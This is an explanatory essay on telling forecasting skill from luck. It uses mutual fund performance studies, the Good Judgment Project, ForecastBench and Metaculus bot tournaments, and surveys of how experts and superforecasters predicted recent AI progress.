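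Fund returns are correlated too, so Fama and French simulated luck by resampling real records. They took data on 3,156 US funds over 273 months, from 1984 to 2006, and estimated each fund's alpha, its return beyond that of a passive portfolio with similar exposures. They subtracted this alpha from the fund's monthly returns, so that no fund had any alpha in the adjusted data. Then they drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and estimated the alphas again. They did this 10,000 times. In each draw, they used the same months for every fund, so the simulated returns rose and fell together as the real ones had.

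The researchers ranked the funds by alpha divided by its standard error, so that a short, erratic record would count less than a long, steady one. The table compares the real rankings with the average simulated ranking.

| Position in the ranking | Luck alone | Real funds, after fees | Real funds, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (near the bottom) | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
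| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, the best real funds did no better than the luckiest funds in simulations where every manager had just enough skill to cover their costs. Before fees, more funds did very well or very badly than luck would usually produce, although luck alone matched the real 95th percentile in about 8% of the simulations. Fama and French estimate that true alpha before fees has a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. That would mean fewer than one manager in six adds more than 1.25 points a year, which is roughly what the average fund charged.

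Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, used a similar method and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They calculated that, of 1,788 funds with at least five years of history, nine would have an alpha above 10% a year after costs by luck alone, but 29 did. They also found that the top tenth of funds kept some of their lead, contrary to Carhart.

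Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on simulated funds whose skill they had set. When no fund had any skill, the method of Kosowski and colleagues still found skill in 8.5% to 23.2% of trials, depending on which part of the ranking it used, though it should have done so in only 5%. It did not draw the funds' individual results and the market's movements from the same months, so it underestimated how extreme results could be by luck alone. Fama and French's method instead tended to miss real skill, detecting it in at most 15% of trials when 5% of the funds were skilled.

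Funds with short records caused the problem. In one example, a fund with 23 months of history had anywhere from 11 to about 42 months in the simulations, and the shorter versions often had extreme scores. These scores exaggerated the effect of luck. Harvey and Liu suggest keeping Fama and French's method but requiring more data, for instance 60 months per fund, and their results with this change fall between those of the two earlier papers. Even then, in one set of trials, the method detected the skilled 5% less than a quarter of the time. A similar test on a forecasting contest could easily miss a few excellent forecasters, especially if many entrants had answered only ten or twenty questions.

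### The same simulation with economic forecasters

*Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?* (D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan, working paper 2010, journal version 2012) adapted this approach to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists, mostly from business, predict output and inflation every quarter. The data covered 309 people between 1968 and 2009, with about twenty forecasts each.

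Some quarters are much harder to predict than others, so the researchers divided each person's squared error by the average squared error for that quarter. A score of 1 is therefore average, and lower is better. They then randomly shuffled the errors among participants within each quarter and recalculated everyone's score. Each simulated forecaster joined and left the survey at the same time as a real one. Repeating the shuffle 1,000 times showed the range of scores to expect if all the forecasters were equally good.

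Among all 309 people, a forecaster who did better than 95% of the others at predicting current output scored 0.249 (lower is better). The shuffled data gave scores between 0.156 and 0.326 for that position, so the real score was not unusual. But many of the top forecasters had made only a few predictions. Among the 176 people with at least ten, the same position scored 0.503, better than the shuffled range of 0.531 to 0.632. The worst forecaster scored 6.7, far outside the shuffled range of about 2.0 to 3.4.

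A few terrible forecasters make everyone else look good, because they raise the average error and shuffling spreads their mistakes over the whole group. When D'Agostino and colleagues removed the worst-scoring fifth and repeated the test, the leaders' scores fell within the range expected from luck, or at its edge. They concluded that most participants were about equally good and that a minority was clearly worse. Carhart similarly found that bad performance lasted longer than good, so it may be easier to identify poor forecasters than skilled ones.

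I would not put too much weight on the last step of this test, though.

Dropping people because of their scores removes some who were merely unlucky and makes the remaining scores look more alike. Hounyo and Lahiri (2023), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, reanalysed the survey with a method that allows for links between different people's errors and between one person's errors over time. They found convincing evidence that some forecasters really are better. Harvey and Liu also list the paper by D'Agostino and colleagues among those their criticisms affect.

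Skill may also depend on circumstances. *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* (Rich and Tracy, 2021) found that in a similar survey run by the European Central Bank, some participants did relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones. A test that averages over both could make two such people look equally good. Anyone who picked forecasters during a calm period could also be misled about how well they would do in a crisis.

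Shuffling also breaks up each person's set of forecasts, so the simulated forecasters have no consistent outlook on AI. Real forecasters often have one, and someone whose outlook happened to match that year's events could score better than almost anyone in the shuffled data without any skill.

### How many of the apparent winners are false

Suppose we test 500 forecasters one at a time, using a test that someone with no skill has a 5% chance of passing. Forty pass. If 90% of the 500 have no skill, then

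500 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 22.5

of the passes should be due to luck. That is 56% of the 40, so a forecaster who passed is more likely to be lucky than skilled. The share of passes that are due to luck is called the false discovery rate.

In practice nobody knows that 90% have no skill. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimates the percentage from the test results. Each fund has a p-value, the probability that luck alone would put its alpha at least that far from zero, in either direction. For funds whose true alpha is zero, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Very good and very bad funds mostly have small p-values. So nearly all funds with p-values above, say, 0.6 should have a true alpha of zero, and they should make up 40% of all zero-alpha funds. If 180 of 500 forecasters had p-values above 0.6, we would estimate that 180/0.4, or 450,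 were no better or worse than the baseline.

Using data from 1975 to 2006, Barras and colleagues estimated that 75% of funds had zero alpha after expenses. They found a significant proportion of skilled funds before 1996, but almost none by 2006. But their method tends to overlook moderate skill. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) found that, in simulations, the method classed 65% of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% a year as having zero alpha. The real share of zero-alpha funds is therefore probably below 75%.

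In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) applies a false discovery test to forecasters on ForecastBench. Dominus is a pseudonym, so readers cannot judge the author's background or interests, but the post explains the method and links to the code. The analysis covers 527 entrants, nearly all of them AI systems, with at least 50 resolved questions each from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Dominus compared each entrant's forecasts with the market price, or with the crowd's forecast on sites without trading, then resampled the questions 2,000 times to see how much the entrant's average edge could vary by chance.

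After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 entrants were worse than the market price and none was better. An AI system called Cassi (edge +0.022, p = 0.004) and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters (edge +0.017, p = 0.017) would each have counted as better if tested alone. But 90 entrants were not clearly worse than the market, and about two of them should have looked this good by luck even if none had a real edge.

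The correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with rank. With 527 tests and a false discovery rate of 5%, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0001. Cassi's 0.004 would have passed only if more than 40 entrants had done at least as well.

Dominus argues that the two leaders don't need this correction because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, since the organisers chose them as the human comparison in 2024, before anyone knew their scores. The argument is weaker for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute named it in a July 2026 report on whether AI systems had caught up with superforecasters, because it had ranked above them on market questions. Cassi was chosen for its high score, and that score was then tested on largely the same questions,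 which is the problem the correction is meant to solve.

Even the superforecasters' result rests on little evidence. It comes from 57 questions that 39 people answered once, in July 2024. If the outcomes were related, the p-value is too small. The result is also for the group's median, so it doesn't show which of the 39 were skilled.

The baseline was also slightly unfair to entrants. They saw a price that was ten days old when their forecasts were due, but Dominus scored them against the price on the due date. On questions where both prices are known, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. An entrant who copied the price they saw would therefore have an edge of about −0.008, and some of the 442 may have done no worse than that.

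### Entrants who drop out

All these tests can suffer from survivorship bias, which arises when researchers see only the people who stayed. About a third of the funds in Carhart's data had closed by the end of 1993, and the worse a fund's results in one year, the more likely it was to disappear in the next. Poor performers still disappear more often. In Canada, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Canada Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 25.3% of the funds in the bottom half over one five-year period closed or merged during the next, compared with 10.0% of those in the top half. A database that lists only existing funds leaves out many of the failures and makes the average manager look better than they were.

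Carhart dealt with survivorship bias by including funds that had closed and keeping each fund in its group until the month it disappeared. An organiser of forecasting contests can similarly fix the list of entrants at the start of the first season and report how many from each part of the ranking returned for the next. If mainly the weak forecasters leave, those who stay face tougher competition, and a forecaster whose skill has not changed will fall in the ranking. If the best ones leave, perhaps because someone has hired them, the remaining group may show less persistence than the original group would have.

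People can also skip individual questions. ForecastBench accounts for this by ranking AI entrants only if they answer at least 95% of the questions, and by filling in a forecast of 50% wherever one is missing.

Fund companies can make their records look better before the public sees them. They often start several small funds with their own money and open only the successful ones to investors. Fund databases then include the good early results. Fama and French reduced this bias by ignoring each fund until it held $5 million. An AI developer could likewise test ten versions of a forecasting system and advertise only the best, and a pundit could bring up old predictions only when they came true. Registering the forecaster as well as the forecasts before the questions resolve would remedy this.

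### Why a skilled fund manager may show no persistence

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green proposed in 2004 that managers' skill could be real and permanent even though investors' returns did not persist. As Fama and French describe the model, investors put more money into a fund after it does well. Larger funds are harder to run well, because good ideas are limited and large trades move prices against the buyer. Investors keep adding money until the fund's expected alpha, after costs, is zero.

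Suppose a manager's best ideas earn $10 million a year more than the market, however much money the fund holds. With $100 million under management, that is an extra return of 10%. If the fund grows to $1 billion, the extra return falls to 1%, and after a 1% annual fee investors earn no more than the market. Carhart's test would then show a former winner with average returns, even though the manager is as skilled as before.

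The evidence for the model is mixed. It fits Barras and colleagues' finding that most funds have zero alpha after expenses. Kosowski and colleagues think the persistent performance of their top tenth of funds shows that the adjustment takes time. Fama and French reject most of the model's predictions about returns, because funds as a whole in their data had an alpha of about -0.8 to -1 percentage point a year after costs. They also point out that one active investor can beat the market before costs only at another's expense, so active investors cannot all have the positive alpha the model gives them.

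Forecasters do not have this excuse. If a thousand people start relying on Dana's probabilities, Dana's Brier score does not get any worse.

Competitors who catch up can, however, produce an effect like the one Berk and Green describe. If other entrants copy Dana, or traders use Dana's forecasts to set a market price, the crowd median or the price will come to reflect Dana's information. Dana's edge over that baseline will then shrink even though the forecasts are as accurate as before. Researchers can check for this by also comparing Dana with a fixed rule, such as always forecasting "no change", which doesn't improve when others copy Dana. If Dana's edge over the median or price has shrunk but the edge over the fixed rule is as large as before on similar questions, the others have caught up.

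Forecasters may also differ from fund managers in other ways. Share prices already reflect the work of thousands of well-paid professionals, so beating the market is very hard. Few AI questions attract that much attention, so skilled forecasters may stand out more easily. But there is far less data to judge them on. Harvey and Liu want 60 monthly returns before they judge a fund, whereas Dana's 60 related questions may be worth fewer than five independent ones.

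## Whether skill lasts on questions about world events

A few dozen related questions about AI may be too few to show whether someone like Dana is skilled. Researchers who study forecasts of world events have had far more data. The Good Judgment Project followed thousands of volunteers for four years as they made forecasts on subjects as unrelated as deaths in the South China Sea and United Nations recognition of a Palestinian state. If forecasting skill lasts at all, it should be easiest to detect in such data.

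### The Good Judgment Project

The tournament ran from 2011 to 2015, with five research teams and a control group answering the same questions. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) says that most questions concerned events between one month and one year away. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project's combined forecast scored 60% better than the control group's in the first year and 78% better in the second.

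Mellers and other project members also randomly assigned the project's volunteers to work alone or in teams, and with or without training in probability. About an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%, with some benefit in all four years. Teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals.

Each year's superforecasters, the most accurate 2%, worked together in elite teams the following year. There were about sixty of them after the first year. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out that the cut-off is a convention, with nothing to suggest a natural gap between the people just above it and those just below. The superforecasters were still very good. Doug Lorch, the best of them in the second year, had an average Brier score of 0.07 on questions where giving every answer the same probability would have scored about 0.27.

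About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and accuracy across all the project's forecasters had a year-to-year correlation of 0.65. Kokotajlo takes both figures from *Superforecasting*, the popular book by Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, rather than from the project's research papers. I would treat 0.65 as approximate, because I don't know how many people the calculation covered or how it treated those who dropped out. The research papers support the general finding. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that the superforecasters defied regression to the mean two years in a row.

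### How much of the lead should have survived

With a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, a forecaster who finishes two standard deviations above average should expect to finish 1.3 above average next time. If scores follow a bell curve, that means falling from the top 2% or so to the top 10%. Among the fund managers, whose reliability was about 0.08, someone who finished two standard deviations above average should expect to finish only 0.16 above it next time, which is barely better than average. Forecasting world events therefore looks much more like a lasting skill than picking shares does, though superforecasters have a weaker record on AI.

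The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.65. If we assume again that scores follow a bell curve in both years, a correlation of 0.65 would mean that about 16 of the sixty superforecasters repeated their top 2% finish, compared with about one if results were pure luck. The reported 70% would be 42 people, which would require a correlation of about 0.95.

Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, so some of the discrepancy may come from that assumption, or from how the project decided who kept the title. The project also changed the conditions in which these people worked between the two years, which could explain the discrepancy too.

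### Effort and elite teams

Members of the elite teams were more likely than other forecasters to share news and ask their teammates questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. But the project promoted the top 2% as a group, which left no equally good forecasters in ordinary teams to compare them with. The randomised experiments show that teamwork helps ordinary volunteers, but they cannot show how much of the superforecasters' later lead came from working with one another.

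In the online discussion *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?*, a participant describes a graph of the project's results that compares superforecasters with a group labelled "top-team individuals". The gap between them was wide in the second and third years but not in the first, before the elite teams existed. Regression to the mean should have narrowed the superforecasters' lead after the year in which they earned the title, so something else must have widened it.

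Another participant in that discussion, a superforecaster from the start, thinks much of the top forecasters' lead came from time and diligence. On this account, the largest difference between them and the rest was how often they updated their forecasts. Many people with poor scores had stopped visiting the site, so their forecasts became outdated. The best forecasters followed the news and sometimes changed a forecast after the event had happened but before the question closed.

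Such late changes improve a score because the project scored each person's current forecast every day and averaged the results. Suppose two people give 70% to an event that happens two days before a 20-day question closes. One never updates the forecast and scores 0.09. The other moves to 100% for the last two days and scores 0.081, without having foreseen anything more. Comparing forecasts made on the same day would remove this advantage.

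The project's data partly support the superforecaster's account. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed two years of forecasts on 199 questions. People who updated more often and spent longer on each question were more accurate, but those who attempted more questions were not. Intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork also predicted accuracy. A model that combined all these factors had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, almost the same as the 0.65 for the previous year's results. The comparison favours the model because the researchers fitted it to the same scores they tested it on, whereas the previous year's results came before the scores they predicted.

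Tetlock calls commitment to updating and self-improvement the strongest predictor of becoming a superforecaster, about three times as strong as intelligence. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim and for an explanation of how Tetlock measured this commitment, but found neither.

If effort explains part of the lead, the 0.65 reflects effort as well as ability. Someone who reads the news for hours every day this year will probably do so next year, and their scores will persist partly for that reason. Kokotajlo suspects that the figure is also too low in one respect, because volunteers have children, fall ill or change jobs, and their accuracy suffers for reasons that an employer could see and allow for.

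For someone choosing a forecaster, persistent effort is nearly as useful as persistent talent, provided the effort continues. The superforecaster in the online discussion likewise recommends relying on superforecasters for as long as they keep doing what made them good. But superforecasters built their track record through ability, working with teammates and updating their forecasts, and one who answers a single survey alone, with no reason to come back to it, has only the ability.

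### Past accuracy against intelligence tests

In 2017 the same US intelligence research agency launched a follow-up tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. It randomly assigned volunteers to three research groups at the start of each of two seasons, so no group could gain an advantage by recruiting the best forecasters. One of the groups, SAGE, studied how soon past accuracy becomes a better guide to a forecaster's skill than personal traits.

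SAGE gave 1,939 volunteers about 50 minutes of tests before the first season. Only 559 then made forecasts, and the main analysis covers the 326 who made at least five. The season had 188 questions, but the average participant answered only about 14, so two people could have almost no questions in common. One could also have forecast mostly near the deadline, when most questions are easier.

To allow for this, SAGE borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates people's ability and the properties of each question at the same time. In its standard form, for questions with right and wrong answers,

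chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the person has a 50% chance of being right. The remaining number, a, measures how well the question separates more able people from less able ones. If a is 2, a person whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance of being right, and a person one unit below it has a 12% chance. If a is 0.5, those chances are 62% and 38%, so the result is much weaker evidence of who is better.

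Since forecasters give probabilities instead of right or wrong answers, SAGE applied the idea to a transformed Brier score and allowed for each question getting easier as its resolution approached. Good forecasts then count for more on questions that better distinguish between forecasters. SAGE also tried a simpler method, which adjusts a person's average score for timing but weights all questions equally.

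Intelligence, measured before the season, consistently predicted accuracy. Intelligence and the other traits were most useful early on, when few questions had resolved. As more questions resolved, past accuracy became the stronger predictor, and SAGE's estimates of skill did better than the simpler averages many earlier studies had used.

These results agree with the Good Judgment Project's on the main point, that accuracy on some questions predicts accuracy on others. They cover a shorter period, because each season lasted six to eight months. They also come from unusually persistent volunteers, because more than four in five of those who took the tests never forecast or made too few forecasts to be included in the main analysis.

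### Spotting good forecasters early

Atanasov and Himmelstein think an organiser who can wait for a full season of results should choose forecasters as the Good Judgment Project did. Many organisers cannot wait, because they lack the money or their questions will not resolve for years. Atanasov and Himmelstein therefore reviewed more than 40 measures that might identify skill sooner and sorted them into five kinds, listed here roughly from most to least strongly related to accuracy.

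| Kind of measure | What it uses | Needs resolved questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Brier scores, item response models | Yes |
| Agreement with others | Distance from the group's combined forecast | No |
| Behaviour | How often people update, how much time they spend, what reasons they write | No |
| Disposition | Tests of reasoning, thinking style and personality | No |
| Expertise | Knowledge tests, education, publications, self-rated knowledge | No |

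Before the outcome of a question is known, the best substitute for a forecaster's accuracy is how closely they agree with other forecasters. The group's combined forecast is usually more accurate than those of most of its members, so someone whose forecasts stay close to it is probably close to the truth as well. If the group says 30%, a forecaster who says 35% gets a penalty of 0.0025 and one who says 70% gets 0.16. But the measure also penalises a forecaster who is right when the group is wrong. An organiser who used it to choose people for a question about catastrophic risk would mostly choose those who already agreed with the majority.

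Expertise ranks last as a way of finding accurate forecasters, which matters to a minister who would otherwise choose them by publications and job titles. Knowing the subject does help, but it is generally a weaker guide to accuracy than what people do on a forecasting site.

These relationships are all correlations, so they are more useful for choosing forecasters than for improving them. Frequent updating may be a sign that a forecaster cares about being right. If an organiser started paying for every update, forecasters who don't care would update too, and frequent updating would become a much less useful sign.

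### When rivals improve

Superforecasters can still beat a good baseline. In November 2026, Good Judgment, the company that maintains the superforecaster list, published *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). On the day before the US elections, the superforecasters' probabilities for 16 Senate races had an average Brier score of 0.086, better than the 0.101 for prices on the prediction market Polymarket. Those scores assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call, but the superforecasters would have scored better with either result.

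This is weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be. About four fifths of the lead comes from Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan. In each of them the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did, and the Democrat won. The lead therefore largely reflects one correct judgment, about how well Democrats would do that night. The evidence is also weaker because the company scored its own forecasts.

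A lead can also shrink because rivals catch up, which Metaculus has been measuring directly since 2024. In most seasons it has compared ten professional forecasters with a team of about ten bots, AI programs that forecast without human help. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and chooses the bot team by its results on a different set of questions. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, give these scores:

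| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no significant difference (p = 0.935) |

Within a year of the fourth season, the professionals had lost most of their lead over the bots. The intervals for mid-2025 and spring 2026 are too far apart for luck to be a good explanation. It had been reasonable to conclude from the first four seasons that the lead was stable, and Metaculus notes that the bots' true score might have been −15 in all four.

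The competing bots became much better, although in principle the professionals could also have become worse. One of Metaculus's own bots, which ran OpenAI's o3 model with a standard prompt, came second among the bots in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, a bot with the same model and much the same prompt finished outside the top 20.

The professionals' remaining lead is easier to see when they compete as individuals. They took nine of the top ten places on a combined leaderboard in spring 2026 and six in the summer, including the top four. Bots also differ in skill. The ten that had done best on other questions scored −0.26 against the professionals in the summer, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A good record on one set of questions therefore helped identify bots that did well on another set in the same season.

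Results from ForecastBench support the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The p-value for a difference was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. These p-values do not show that the systems and the superforecasters perform equally well.

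The superforecasters' forecasts were also two years old. The institute warned that the statistical adjustment it uses to compare them with newer systems becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its objection fits the evidence on elite teams. If discussion and updating produced part of the superforecasters' lead in the original tournament, a test with little of either will understate how well they usually do. Good Judgment also asks whether the top systems add anything to the market prices they are given, since the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices.

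Some experienced forecasters have nevertheless changed their minds. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks language models are close to matching the best people on social and political questions (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), having written a year earlier that they could not compete. In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest that was also open to people.

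### A record belongs to one version

A person who forecast well last year has much the same knowledge and habits this year, but an AI system can keep its name while its developer replaces the model, the prompt or the way it searches for news. Between January and July 2026, for example, Cassi changed how its system gathers and organises information, so its record for that period covers more than one version of the system.

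Newer versions of a model are usually better, but not reliably better at forecasting. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt and different models. The bot with GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 relative to the others, and the one with the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6. The intervals around those scores overlap widely, so the older model may not be better. Even so, it would not have been safe to assume that the upgrade would improve the forecasts. A new version might have more knowledge but also make more overconfident forecasts, or it might respond differently to a prompt that suited the old one.

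Developers can test a new version of a bot quickly. The bots in the spring tournament were scored on 297 questions in a little over three months, about as many as a busy volunteer in the Good Judgment Project might have answered in several years. A buyer can therefore ask for the current version's own record, as long as the questions resolve within months.

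## How experts, superforecasters and survey respondents have done on AI progress

People who forecast AI have track records on far fewer resolved questions than the Good Judgment Project's volunteers had. The evidence comes from a handful of contests and surveys since 2021, which asked different people overlapping questions. In most of them, forecasters underestimated what AI systems would soon be able to do. The results differ on whether experts or superforecasters were further off.

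### Two contests on the same benchmarks

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), scores rose much faster than the forecasters expected, both in this contest and in a follow-up for 2023. AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

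The XPT covered both benchmarks and found the opposite order. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters, and rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Forecasting ran from June to 31 October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025 AI systems had far exceeded most participants' expectations on four measures, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given those results.

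| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

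The climate questions help explain how the experts could lose their advantage. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The experts' better results on AI could come from knowing the subject, or from an optimism that specialists in many fields share and that happened to match the pace of AI progress.

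Individual participants of both kinds failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and an extended trend. This is less bad than it sounds, because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a forecast of no change does well on those. The same forecast would have done very badly on the four AI results. Participants outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile.

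Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That is more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups, so combining the forecasts would have helped much more than choosing the most accurate group. Even the median did not beat extending the trend, though there was weak evidence that it beat predicting no change.

### The monthly panel

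LEAP has more participants than the XPT and asks them much more about AI. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's (2025) report on the second survey lists answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists, 97 policy researchers, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

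Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Differences among the four kinds of expert, who included economists and computer scientists, were small and rarely significant, but individuals within each group disagreed a lot. On the questions where people could express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

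The Forecasting Research Institute has commented on how some of these forecasts turned out, but in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* it was still looking forward to identifying the most accurate panellists. Todd (2026), a member of the panel, makes the broadest comparison with outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table combines figures from these sources.

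| Question | Median forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Experts 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
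| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters about 4% | 5.7% |

All five results were higher than forecasters expected or on course to be, but the evidence is better for some than for others.

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and AI systems reached that score more than three years early. In the meantime, however, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable, and any forecaster who had allowed for faulty problems would have been right to do so at the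 time.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. Experts expected AI to score 33% at the end of 2030, a score OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has already reached by solving 5 problems in a set of 15. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added two to the problems AI systems had already solved. The forecast was still much too low. Todd reports that the best score reached 53% by the end of the year, which would be eight problems if the set was the same size. But each problem changes the score by almost 7 percentage points, so the exact size of the miss is not very informative.

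The third question uses a measure from METR, a group that tests AI agents. METR measures the length of a software task by how long human experts take to do it, then finds the longest tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. When the panel began answering on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and within three weeks METR had measured a system at just over twice that. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this result was already in the range that experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year, more than seven months away. Their median forecasts are likely to be too low, but the May result had not yet passed them.

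For the forecasts about work, panellists saw a baseline from an early version of a study, which estimated that AI was used in 2% of work hours in November 2024. A later version put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who saw the 2% baseline and forecast 4% for the end of 2025 was predicting that AI use would double. If the outcome of 5.7% is on the same basis as the revised baseline, use grew by only about 40%. These forecasters would then have overestimated growth but still forecast too low a level, because the baseline they saw was too low.

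Early results also favour people who expect fast progress, as they do on questions with deadlines, because a benchmark forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low in 2026 but can't be shown to be too high until 2030. The median expert also predicted that by 2030 autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips and 15% of adults would use AI for companionship every day. Those forecasts might be far too high, but no one can count them as mistakes yet.

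Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic growth or employment so far. Some of the panel's best-known questions do not test knowledge of AI directly. When experts gave a "rapid" scenario a 23% chance on average, they were predicting how the average panellist would describe the state of AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out that it had misdescribed what this question measured, according to the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

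By the spring of 2026, superforecasters no longer predicted slower AI progress than experts on several questions. The institute asked panellists to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did and nine years earlier than the median member of the public.

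### A survey by people who expected fast progress

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Its 421 respondents, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, were a very different group from LEAP's. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior. Of the 73% with some professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that beat humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction.

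These people did well on benchmarks, less well on public concern about technology, and badly on revenue.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Figure shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = expert reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
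| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
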